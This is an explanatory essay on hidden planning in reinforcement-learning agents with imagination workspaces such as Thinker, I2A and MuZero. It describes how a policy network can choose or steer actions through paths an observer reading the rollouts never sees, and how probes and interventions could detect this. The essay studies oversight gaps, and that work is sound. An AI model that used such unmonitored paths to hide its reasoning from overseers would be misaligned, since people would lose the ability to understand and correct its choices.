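# Hidden planning in the policy network of agents that have an explicit imagination workspace

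## What is an imagination workspace, and what would count as hidden planning?

An imagination workspace is the part of an artificial agent where it tries out sequences of actions in a simulator before acting for real. A person with access to the workspace can see which actions the agent tested and what the simulator predicted for each. The agent also has a policy network, a neural network that chooses actions based on the available information. This network does its own computations using activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and these computations are much harder to read.

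Hidden planning is planning in the policy network's activations rather than in the workspace. Training can produce it without anyone designing it, because training strengthens whatever internal computation leads to good actions. If an agent with a workspace also plans this way, its imagined trials show only part of how it chose an action, and a person who oversees the agent by reading them could miss the hidden planning that led to that action.

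### Sokoban and the basic terms

Researchers who study planning in such agents often use the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the player walks around an 8x8 grid with walls and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free, but the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there, and if that corner has no target, the level has become unsolvable, perhaps dozens of moves before the player runs out of useful things to do. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that nobody expects to find a fast method that solves levels of every size.

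An agent that learns Sokoban by reinforcement learning starts out playing badly and improves by trial and error. After each action it receives a reward, which is just a number. Bush and colleagues' agent loses 0.01 at every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target and gains 10 when all four boxes are in place. The agent's policy gives a probability for each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

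G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. A board with a box stuck in an empty corner has a low value even before any penalty, because the agent can no longer earn the 10 points for finishing.

A world model predicts what an action will lead to. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow and a broad sense of the term. In the narrow sense, common in reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, together with a second function that predicts the reward. In the broad sense, it is a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The narrow sense is enough for Sokoban, and a program containing the game's rules does the same job as a learned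 model. To produce a rollout, an agent gives the model an action, then gives it another action from the state it predicted, and so on. A five-step rollout in Sokoban consists of five actions, five predicted boards and five predicted rewards.

Decision-time planning means choosing the current action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. Bush and colleagues contrast it with background planning, in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy. An agent that plans only in the background may run no rollouts when it acts. Hidden planning is a kind of decision-time planning, so from here on "planning" alone means decision-time planning.

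### Three kinds of agent

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) divides agents into three classes based on their training algorithm.

*Explicit planning agents* plan with a simulator or a world model. One such agent, MuZero, runs a search procedure written by its designers (Monte Carlo tree search) on a learned model and picks the action that the search visited most often. Another, Thinker, has extra actions for operating a world model and learns for itself how to use them.

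*Implicit planning agents* have no world model and no planning algorithm but still behave as if they planned. Chung and colleagues' example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that runs several rounds of internal computation before each move and plays better when given more rounds. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and later Bush and colleagues found that such networks contain plans that influence what the agent does.

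*Non-planning agents* have no model or algorithm for planning and show no planning-like behaviour. They usually do poorly at puzzles like Sokoban. Chung and colleagues' example is an agent trained with IMPALA, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

These classes are useful, but they mix two criteria. Explicit planning agents are classified by their design, whereas the other two classes are distinguished from each other only by behaviour. The definition of an explicit planning agent does not cover what its policy network computes internally, so a Thinker agent, for example, may or may not plan in its activations as well as in its workspace. Chung and colleagues remark that people can typically interpret the plan of an explicit planning agent, whereas the plan of an implicit one is in hidden activations. This does not imply that an agent with a readable plan has no other plan, and Chung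 and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### What counts as planning

Many definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require an explicit model. They rule out hidden planning by stipulation, which doesn't settle whether it occurs. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) imagine a deep network that has learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly, and question whether a definition should exclude it because nobody can point to the model. They instead judged planning by behaviour, looking for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data and makes good use of extra thinking time.

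Bush and colleagues point out that some mechanism other than planning might produce the behavioural signs of planning. This problem is worse for agents with a workspace, because their rollouts may well produce every one of these signs, which therefore provide no evidence about the policy network.

Bush and colleagues propose a test that looks at the mechanism without requiring an explicit model. An agent plans if it

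- forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

How the agent predicts the consequences does not matter. In Sokoban, a network would pass the test if its activations represented a route for pushing a box to a target, if it dropped that route because the box would block a corridor, and if its next move belonged to the replacement route. The test is demanding because it requires evaluation. A network could represent its own next five moves out of something like habit, and those representations could even help produce the moves, without the network comparing where they lead. By this test, the network in Guez and colleagues' hypothetical case plans if it forms and evaluates plans internally, but not if it has learned a huge number of shortcuts that happen to agree with the planner, however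 well it plays.

Planning is also more than look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) distinguish representing future moves along a single line of play from comparing several lines, which they call search. Evidence that a network represents the move after next is evidence of look-ahead, but not enough to establish search.

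A good heuristic requires no look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork in chess, where one knight attacks two pieces at once. A network can learn to favor forks from the geometry of the current position. The Sokoban equivalent is something like "do not push a box into a corner without a target". An agent that follows this rule avoids many irreversible mistakes without predicting anything. Many such rules together might produce strong play, so strong play alone does not rule out heuristics.

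Memorised responses are easier to rule out than heuristics. Guez and colleagues randomly generated many Sokoban levels and kept a separate set for testing, so an agent could not succeed by storing the right move for every board it had seen. This does not rule out heuristics, because they carry over to new levels just as planning does.

### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it, and they mostly use two methods.

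A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues chose, for each square of the board, the direction in which the next box will leave it, with "never" as a fifth answer. They ran the agent, recorded its activations at every step, and afterwards labelled each square with what had happened. A linear probe learns one vector w for each answer and picks the answer with the highest score w·g, where g is the activations. The probe has to be simple, because a complex one might solve the puzzle itself and appear to find a plan that the network never made. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a less informative input, and only the margin over this baseline counts as evidence about the network. Bush and colleagues trained their baseline probe on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of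 the chess network with random weights.

An intervention changes something inside a running network to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. An experimenter can add a probe's vector w to the activations, which amounts to writing "no box will leave this square" into the network, and watch where the agent pushes the box. Another common form is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations at one place from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output moves towards the output of the run that was copied from, the activations at that place matter. The choice of inputs is also important. Jenner and colleagues looked for pairs of chess positions that differ in a small detail. The detail had to change the best move but be mostly overlooked by a weaker network, so that the patching would pick out something more sophisticated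 than simple heuristics.

Interventions are needed even when a probe has found a plan, because information can be present in a network without the network using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives an example from language models that complete rhyming couplets. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, probes could predict the word that would end it, and they did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In every other model they tested, patching at the line break had almost no effect, since those models kept going back to the rhyme word at the end of the first line. One possible explanation is that the activations at the line break pick up information about the rhyme by attending to that word, but later computation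 doesn't use that copy of the information.

A probe can also do badly on activations that affect a network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts objects in an image. In its last layers, probes could read the count from the activations for a single object with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same objects, but patching flipped the network's answer. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network has no plan, just as a successful one is weak evidence that it uses the plan. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into separate features and concludes that many of the features a probe relies on are mainly readouts and do not drive behaviour, so a probe may rely on the wrong features even when the network uses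 some of what it reads.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to a network's activations will damage its output whether or not those activations held a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) therefore put a case in a separate "can't say" category when the altered model produces nonsense. They count a case as planning only if suppressing an early representation of a later word removes that word and also changes the words leading up to it.

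If an agent's policy network receives the workspace's rollouts as input, a probe that finds future actions in the network's activations may have found only a copy of those rollouts. The finding is evidence of hidden planning only if the plan is present before the first rollout or contains something the rollouts lack.

### Four possible relations between workspace and hidden planning

Suppose an agent has a workspace and runs rollouts in it before every move. These rollouts could relate to planning in the policy network in four ways.

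The workspace might *replace* hidden planning, so that all comparison of possible futures happens in the rollouts and the network only uses the result. It might *add* to hidden planning, for instance if the network works out routes for the boxes and the rollouts reveal mistakes in them. Hidden planning might *steer* the workspace, for instance if the network has already selected the left box to move first and the rollouts only cover different ways of moving it. Or the network might *ignore* the workspace, so that the rollouts still run but don't affect its action.

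Two experiments can largely distinguish these. One is to feed the network false rollouts. The other is to look for a plan in the activations before the first rollout and alter any plan found.

| Relation | False rollouts | Altered hidden plan |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces | The action follows the false rollouts | There is no plan to alter |
| Adds | Play gets worse but stays better than heuristics alone would allow | The action changes even if the rollouts stay the same |
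| Is steered | The action follows the false rollouts | Different rollouts appear, and the action changes because of them |
| Is ignored | The action stays the same | The action changes, if there is a plan |

An agent that ignores its rollouts may be using heuristics rather than hidden planning. Showing that the workspace has no effect is therefore not enough to show that the network plans, and all three parts of Bush and colleagues' test are still needed.

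A simpler experiment is to remove the workspace and see how well the agent plays. A network that always received rollouts during training may play badly without them because its input is unfamiliar, even if it can plan, so poor play is only modest evidence that the workspace has replaced planning inside the network. Good play without the workspace is more informative, though it could also come from heuristics.

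The four relations are also not exclusive. Hidden planning could both steer the rollouts and influence the action separately, and an agent might rely on its rollouts only in hard levels. Steering is probably the easiest to overlook, because the rollouts determine the action under both steering and replacement, so false rollouts produce the same result in both cases. Under steering, however, a hidden process has already selected which possibilities get a rollout, and an observer who reads the workspace never sees the others. To detect steering, an experimenter would have to read a plan from the activations before the first rollout, check whether it predicts which rollouts the agent will run, and then change the plan to see whether the rollouts change with it.

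## Which parts of a workspace agent can influence its actions without appearing in the rollouts?

The best-known workspace agents all have direct paths, which are routes by which information reaches the chosen action without passing through the rollouts that an observer can read. Whether a workspace can replace hidden planning depends partly on these paths. Without them, the policy network would have little besides the rollouts to plan with. Identifying an agent's direct paths narrows down where an experimenter should look for planning in its activations, but does not prove that such planning happens.

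Thinker is a good agent to analyze because it learns for itself how to use its world model and because *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) describes its networks layer by layer.

### How Thinker produces and scores rollouts

Chung and colleagues take an ordinary environment such as Sokoban and insert extra steps before each real move. During these extra steps, the agent's actions go to a world model instead of the game. The extra steps and the real move that follows them form a stage of K steps. K is usually 20, so the agent takes 19 imaginary steps and then one real step.

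At each imaginary step, the agent makes two choices. The *imaginary action* is a move, such as "up", which the model applies to the board the agent is currently imagining. The *reset action* determines whether the agent returns to the real board to start a new rollout. The agent must reset once a rollout reaches the maximum search depth L of 5, because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead. At the last step of the stage, the agent chooses a *real action*, which the game carries out.

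The game gives no reward for imaginary steps. Chung and colleagues added a bonus for finding promising rollouts, which fades to zero during training, but it made little difference. They also set the discount per step to γ^(1/K), so that a whole stage discounts later rewards by γ, as one move would in the original game. For Sokoban γ is 0.97, which gives about 0.9985 per step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the imaginary, reset and real actions together. The training doesn't specify how to search, so the agent could learn a known search algorithm, or learn to ignore the model if planning did not help.

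The rollouts in a stage form a tree. The real board is the root, every imagined board is a node, and moves connect them. For a rollout that goes from the root through nodes 1 to n, the rollout return is

g = γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γⁿr̂ₙ + γⁿ⁺¹v̂ₙ

where r̂ᵢ is the predicted reward for reaching node i and v̂ₙ is the predicted value of the last board.

Suppose a rollout has three moves, the last of which pushes a box onto a target. If the predicted rewards are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, and the predicted value of the last board is 8, the rollout return is −0.097 − 0.094 + 0.821 + 7.082, or about 7.71. Suppose another three-move rollout pushes the box into a corner, with a predicted reward of −0.1 for every move and a final value of 2. Its return is about 1.49. Most of the difference between the two returns comes from the final values, which estimate the rewards after the rollouts end.

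These numbers are invented, but the final value is bound to matter a lot in Sokoban. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017) reports that its best agents needed about 50 steps to solve a level. Thinker's rollouts cover at most five steps, so the final value has to account for the rest.

### Where the values come from

Thinker's world model, which Chung and colleagues call the dual network, consists of two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The *state-reward network* takes the real board and a sequence of moves, and predicts the resulting boards, the rewards, and whether the game has ended. The *value-policy network* takes the same inputs plus the predicted boards. For each node, it outputs the value v̂ and the base policy π̂, which is a probability for each possible move.

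Chung and colleagues train the base policy to imitate the actions of the full agent. This is a form of distillation, in which a network learns to output immediately what a slower procedure computes. The base policy has to predict, without running any rollouts, the move that the full agent chooses after 19 imaginary steps.

If the predicted boards are inaccurate, the value-policy network can learn to ignore them and work from the real board and the sequence of moves. Chung and colleagues present this as an advantage of the design, but it makes the rollouts harder for an observer to interpret, because the value shown beside a predicted board may not be based on that board.

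### What the actor receives

The actor is Thinker's policy network, the part that chooses all the actions. In the main experiments it receives neither the predicted images nor the complete tree. Its first input is a summary called the tree representation, which describes two nodes, the root and the current node. With |A| possible moves, the description of a node contains

- its predicted reward and value (2 numbers),
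- the base policy at that node (|A| numbers),
- the move that led to it (|A| numbers), and
- three "hints" for each possible next move (3|A| numbers).

The hints for each move are the mean and maximum rollout return over everything the agent has tried after that move, and how often the agent has tried it. The two nodes take 10|A| + 4 numbers. Another K numbers mark the current step of the stage, and five more give the current rollout's return, the rewards it has collected, the best return found so far, the discount at the current depth, and whether a reset has just happened. The total is 10|A| + K + 9, or 79 for five moves and K = 20.

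The actor's second input is the model's hidden state at the current node, which consists of activations from both halves of the dual network. Its shape is 256 × 6 × 6, so it contains 9,216 numbers, more than a hundred times as many as the tree representation. A person can read the tree representation entry by entry, but would need a probe or something similar to interpret the hidden state, because its numbers have no built-in meaning.

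### A stage in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues show a stage in which a trained agent runs four rollouts, pushing different boxes towards targets. The agent then follows the third rollout for its next five real moves, probably because that rollout has a high return. A full stage has at least four rollouts, because three rollouts of five moves use only 15 of the 19 imaginary steps.

At step 1, the actor receives the hidden state, base policy and value for the real board. It has to choose an imaginary move before it has any new rollouts. Say it chooses "right", which pushes the left box. The model predicts the next board and reward, the value-policy network supplies a value and a base policy for that board, and Thinker updates the hints for "right" at the root. At step 2, the actor receives the hidden state for this imagined board and chooses another move.

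After five moves at most, the agent returns to the real board and begins a new rollout, perhaps with the top box. By step 20, the root's hints summarize all the rollouts in 15 numbers, three for each of the five possible moves. The hints for "right" might be a mean return of 5, a maximum of 7.7 and a visit count of 9. The actor can use these numbers to choose its real move, but it doesn't have to.

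When the next stage begins, Thinker keeps the part of the tree below the move it just made, so the new hints can include results from earlier rollouts. Chung and colleagues found that keeping this part of the tree barely affected performance.

### The direct paths in Thinker

Some of Thinker's components receive a spatial representation of the board, and others receive only the tree summary. This matters because planning in Sokoban involves routing boxes around walls and other boxes, which is difficult without a representation of where everything is.

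| Component | Spatial information about the board | Memory | Route to the real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's convolutional network | Yes, through the model's hidden state | None between steps | Feeds the final layer |
| Actor's recurrent network | No, only the tree representation | Within and across stages | Feeds the final layer |
| Value-policy network | Yes | Along each rollout | Through values, the base policy and the hidden state |
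| State-reward network | Yes | Along each rollout | Through predicted boards and rewards, and the hidden state |

The actor processes the model's hidden state with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of a grid. Because this network keeps the grid layout through all six of its residual blocks (groups of layers that each add a correction to their input), it is the most plausible place in the actor for something like a map of box routes.

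However, the convolutional network has no memory, and the actor's recurrent network does not receive the convolutional network's output. If the convolutional network computes a route for the left box at step 1, that route can affect later steps only through the imaginary move it leads the actor to choose, since that move and its results enter the tree representation. So a plan the convolutional network forms before the first rollout would have to steer the rollouts or be computed again later.

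At step 20 the convolutional network influences the real move directly, but by then its input has changed. According to Thinker's pseudocode, the actor receives the hidden state of the last imagined board, even if it has just chosen to reset. To plan the real move, the network would have to recover the positions of the player and boxes on the real board from this hidden state. It might be able to, since the last imagined board is at most five moves away and the model computed its hidden state from the real board. Chung and colleagues say the hidden state contains rich information about both the root and the predicted states.

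The actor's final layer makes this path easier to study than it might seem. It joins the 256 outputs of the convolutional network, which can be written as c, to the 128 outputs of the recurrent network, m, and computes a score for each real action a:

score(a) = wₐ·c + uₐ·m + bₐ + terms for the previous actions and rewards

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the layer is linear, the contributions of c and m add up, so an experimenter could calculate how much of the actor's preference for "up" over "left" came from each. Chung and colleagues do not report doing this. A large contribution from c would show that the hidden state matters to the choice, though c could reflect heuristics as well as planning.

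The tree representation contains the root's base policy and value at every step, including the last. Unlike the hidden state at step 20, they always describe the real board. They also exist before the first rollout of the stage, so the actor could choose the base policy's most probable move regardless of what the rollouts contained.

The value-policy network can do a lot of computation. In the Sokoban agent, it runs its grid of activations through five residual blocks for the real board, then through the same five blocks again for each imagined move. The value at the end of a five-move rollout therefore comes after 30 blocks, not counting the layers that encode the boards. Taufeeque et al. and Bush et al. found plans in DRC networks, which also apply the same layers repeatedly to a spatial representation. This similarity makes the value-policy network a natural place to look for hidden planning,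 though it doesn't show that the network plans.

If the value-policy network does plan, the workspace shows only the resulting value, a single number, without the reason for it. For example, the network might compute that two boxes will block each other in a corridor twelve moves later. An observer would see a five-move rollout that ends with a low value, and couldn't tell whether the network had predicted the blockage or had merely learned that boards with boxes near corridors tend to go badly.

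The actor's **memory** comes from a recurrent network that combines an LSTM, whose gates control what it keeps and discards, with attention, which retrieves information from particular earlier steps. The attention covers the last 40 steps, or two stages, but the LSTM's state can carry information further. Chung and colleagues included this memory because a plan of five real moves takes 100 steps to carry out.

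The network has three layers, and the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next step. Chung and colleagues took this idea from DRC and thought, based on DRC's design, that it might help with planning. But DRC applies it to a spatial representation, whereas Thinker's recurrent network receives only 79 numbers per step. Thinker's network could compare the returns of different rollouts or remember a sequence of moves that did well, but it could hardly find a new route around a wall because it never receives the positions of the walls.

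The more likely problem with this memory is that a move may depend on rollouts from an earlier stage. If the agent finds a good five-move plan and then carries it out, the rollouts just before the fourth move may explain that move poorly. An observer can deal with this by keeping a full record, since all of the relevant rollouts were visible at some point. In any case, Thinker played about as well without its memory as long as it still had the hints.

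The final layer also receives the agent's last actions and rewards, without further processing. These could encourage habits such as repeating a move, but on their own they contain too little information for planning.

Chung and colleagues think the agent probably uses the model's hidden state for all three kinds of action, but they leave a comprehensive investigation for later. In a separate experiment comparing learned search with handcrafted search, they gave the actor only the tree representation, so that it could not learn to act on the real state directly. The actor still learned to choose better moves than the base policy, which shows that an actor can learn to search from the tree representation alone. The experiment does not show how much the standard Thinker agent relies on the hidden state, because it also used a fixed and very weak base policy, the true rules of the game instead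 of a learned model, and no limit on depth.

### Imagination-Augmented Agents

The Imagination-Augmented Agent (I2A), an older design from Weber and colleagues, has a more obvious direct path. It runs one rollout for each possible action, so five rollouts in Sokoban, usually of five steps each. The first action of each rollout is fixed in advance, and a small network called the rollout policy chooses the rest. Weber and colleagues train this network by distillation from the full agent, much like Thinker's base policy.

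An LSTM then reads each rollout from its last step to its first and turns it into 512 numbers. Weber and colleagues call this part the rollout encoder. It can learn to extract useful information from a rollout, or to ignore the rollout when necessary. Joining the five results gives a vector of 2,560 numbers.

The agent also has what Weber and colleagues call the model-free path, a convolutional network that receives only the real board. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which builds on this agent, describes the path as an attempt to estimate the value and the right action directly from the latest observation. The agent joins this path's output to the 2,560 numbers from the rollouts, and further layers turn the combination into an action. Removing the imagination path would leave an ordinary agent without a world model.

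I2A has a direct, model-free path by design, but that path has little capacity for planning. In Sokoban, it has only three convolutional layers, and based on their filter sizes, each unit in the last layer can respond to a patch of the board about four and a half squares wide. The fully connected layer that follows can combine information from the whole board, but the path has no repeated rounds of computation in which a plan might develop. It seems more likely to compute local heuristics than plans, although this is inferred from its size, not measured.

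The rollout encoder may be the more interesting component to examine. It receives complete predicted images, so it can compute properties of an imagined board that are not explicit in the rollout. Weber and colleagues trained a version of the agent whose world model predicted no rewards, and after much longer training it performed nearly as well as the original. Its rollouts did not label which futures were good, so the networks that process them must have learned to evaluate those futures in activations that an observer of the rollouts cannot see.

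An agent has less control over its rollouts in I2A than in Thinker. I2A runs exactly one rollout for every possible first move, so the agent cannot leave a move out of the workspace because a hidden process has already rejected it. The rollout policy can still influence what follows each first move. In Thinker, the actor also chooses the first moves, and it may use all 19 imaginary steps on one of them.

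### The Imagination-based Planner

*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Imagination-based Planner, an agent that also decides when to imagine. At every step, a *manager* chooses whether to act or to imagine and, if it imagines, from which state. A *controller* proposes the action. The *imagination*, the agent's world model, predicts the result, and a *memory* adds it to a running summary called the plan context.

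Pascanu and colleagues compared three ways of building rollouts. In the first, the agent always imagines from the real state, which gives a set of single actions. In the second, it always continues from the last imagined state, which gives one long chain. In the third, the manager chooses where to continue, which gives a tree. In their experiments, the tree version's manager could choose only between the real state and the last imagined one, which is close to the choice Thinker makes with its reset action.

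The direct paths depend on the task. In one task, the agent used thrusters to steer a spaceship past five planets. The controller was a small neural network that received the plan context and a state, which was the real state whenever the agent took a real action. The manager also received the real state, so either of them could base its output on the planets' positions without using the rollouts. The manager could also skip imagination, and the ship would then fire its thrusters with nothing new in the workspace.

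The other task was a maze in which the goal could be in several places. The controller was a table of learned values Q for moving in each direction from each square, and the agent chose its moves from the sum Q + c, where c stands for the changes the rollouts had made. The direct path was the table Q. Its values were the same wherever the goal was, so the agent needed rollouts to find out where the goal was. Without them, the best it could do was head for the nearest possible goal.

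The maze agent's design comes close to making its workspace replace hidden planning. Its controller has no activations in which to plan, and subtracting Q from Q + c shows what the rollouts contributed. But in some mazes, a learned manager chose where to imagine from. This manager was a convolutional network that received the maze layout, so a hidden process could still have influenced which rollouts took place.

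These advantages came from a very simple controller and a small maze. A table with an entry for every square and direction works in a 5×5 maze, but Sokoban has far too many possible boards for such a table.

### An agent whose rollouts add no information

A model of human planning has the opposite arrangement. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network with 100 units to navigate small mazes. At each step, the network could either move or run a rollout of up to eight imagined moves. After a rollout, the network received the imagined moves as extra input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal.

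The network received the positions of all the walls as input. It also had to learn to predict the goal and the results of its own moves, and its rollouts used those same predictions. As Jensen and colleagues stress, the network therefore already had the information to work out anything a rollout could add. The rollout provided more computation. The trained networks ran rollouts on about 30% of their steps and moved without one on the rest.

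In this agent, the direct path is the whole policy network, and the rollouts affect behaviour only by changing that network's internal state. With enough layers or time, such an agent could in principle do all of its planning internally. Whether it does depends on what training rewards, because the architecture rules out very little.

### Has anyone looked for plans inside such an actor?

A limited search of the literature found no study that probes the actor of Thinker, I2A or the Imagination-based Planner for plans, though one may well exist. Bush and colleagues did decode plans from all three layers of a DRC agent, but that agent has no workspace.

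The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents, including Thinker, using information from inside each agent. For DRC, this was the hidden state at every round of computation. For Thinker, in the main comparison, it was the rollouts and tree representations, which made Thinker's actions much easier to predict. However, the predictor did not receive the actor's activations, so the result cannot show whether they contain a plan that the rollouts lack.

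It also doesn't show that the rollouts alone were responsible. The tree representation includes the base policy and the values, so the predictor also had the value-policy network's suggestions for the next move. An experimenter could separate the two influences by training one predictor on the imagined moves and boards, another on the base policy and values, and a third on the actor's activations, then comparing their performance.

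A direct search for hidden plans in Thinker should probably start at step 1 of a stage, when the actor has the hidden state for the real board but has not yet run a new rollout. The experimenter would also have to clear the memory and the tree left over from the previous stage, or a probe might find only a copy of an old rollout. Bush and colleagues decoded plans square by square, but their probes would need adapting because Thinker's hidden state has a 6×6 grid, which is coarser than the Sokoban board, so each position has to represent several squares. If a probe did find a route for a box in that hidden state, the experimenter would need to trace whether the route came from the actor's convolutional network or was already present in the value-policy network, which might have acquired it by learning to imitate the full agent.

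## Why would training put planning into the policy network when a workspace is available?

The main reason is distillation. Some of the best-known agents that search before acting also train their policy network to output the result of the search in a single pass. When the search finds a move by looking several steps ahead, the network has to produce the same move without running the search, and planning in its activations is one way to do that.

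Thinker's base policy learns in a similar way, but AlphaZero and MuZero are clearer cases because their designers wrote the search procedure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself and uses the rules of the game as its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, which has to learn its world model and also plays Atari video games.

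### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined situations with the real one at the root. For every move a from a situation s, the search stores three numbers. N(s,a) is how many times the search has tried the move, Q(s,a) is the average value it found after the move, and P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the policy network gives the move before any search.

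The search consists of many simulations, each with three stages:

1. Starting at the root, the search follows the move with the highest selection score, then the best-scoring move from the next situation, and so on until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds this situation to the tree, and the network estimates its value and a prior for each move from it.
3. It goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each average value.

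In its simple form, the selection score is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks its real move according to the visit counts at the root.

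### Training the network to match the search

The visit counts also serve as a training target. If π(a) is the share of root visits that went to move a, AlphaZero's loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, and p(a) is the probability it gave move a. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. If 68% of the visits went to one move and 32% to another, training pushes the network towards giving them probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32.

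MuZero's loss contains the same cross-entropy term six times, once for the current situation and once for each of the next five moves. The network receives the observations up to now and the moves the agent went on to make, but not the later observations. It has to use these to predict the visit shares that the search produced at each later step. Training therefore directly favors activations that carry information about future decisions.

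Search results also help set the targets for the value estimates. In Atari, MuZero's value target is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that. For the same purpose, Thinker uses the average rollout return from a later stage.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this kind of training expert iteration. The search is the expert, the network is the apprentice, and the improved network then guides the next search. Anthony, Tian and Barber tested the imitation step on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Their expert used no neural network, ran 10,000 simulations per move, and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game.

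They first trained two networks on 100,000 of the expert's decisions, one to predict only the move the expert chose and the other to predict the visit shares. Both mispredicted the expert's move in 47–48% of positions, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between the two. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the smaller penalty for confusing moves that are about equally good, since such moves have similar visit shares. Training can then focus on positions where the choice matters.

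After training on three further batches of 100,000 decisions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. One pass through the network now played about as well as the search did with 10,000 simulations. Anthony and colleagues then used the network's probabilities to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original search, while doubling the original's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

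### Why the network keeps having something to learn

Distillation would soon stop changing the network if the search only reproduced the network's policy, but the search usually improves on it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest values, which improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. If they are not, distillation can also transfer the search's mistakes to the network.

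Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, describe the improvement mathematically. They prove that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of possible moves. KL(P, y) measures how far y is from the prior P and is zero when they are equal. The search therefore looks for a policy that does well according to its own values without straying too far from the network's prior. With c = 1.25 and two possible moves, λ is about 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800, so the prior matters less as the search gets longer.

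The gains can also accumulate over rounds of training. Suppose a search looks five moves ahead and the network learns to reproduce its results perfectly. When the next search uses this network to evaluate the positions five moves ahead, its results reflect possibilities up to ten moves ahead. Real networks imitate search imperfectly, but in principle a network can come to reflect consequences that no single search explored.

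The network doesn't fully catch up with search, at least in the games where Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero played better with search than without it throughout training, and in Go the gain from longer searches was much larger and persisted. As long as a gap remains, the cross-entropy term keeps pushing the network towards search results it cannot yet produce alone.

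*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study which found that planning helps MuZero mainly during training, by producing more informative data and better targets for the policy network. If so, training transfers much of the workspace's benefit to the policy network.

### Imitating a search without copying it

The cross-entropy term depends only on the network's output probabilities, so a network can match the search's visit shares without building a tree, selecting moves by score or averaging values.

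The policy network cannot contain a literal copy of the search, because a search with 800 simulations can call the network about 800 times. It has to compress the search into a much smaller computation. The Hex results also suggest that a network doesn't need to reproduce each of the search's decisions. Even the first networks, which disagreed with the expert's choice in almost half of the positions, had learned enough that their strength depended on which mistakes they made.

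In Sokoban, a policy network might imitate search with a heuristic that takes less computation than planning. Suppose a search finds that pushing the left box first will block a corridor that the top box needs. The network could learn a heuristic, such as avoiding pushes that leave a box beside a corridor. It could also compute a route for each box, detect that the routes conflict and lower the probability of the push. Both computations would produce the same answer on this board, so their loss would be the same.

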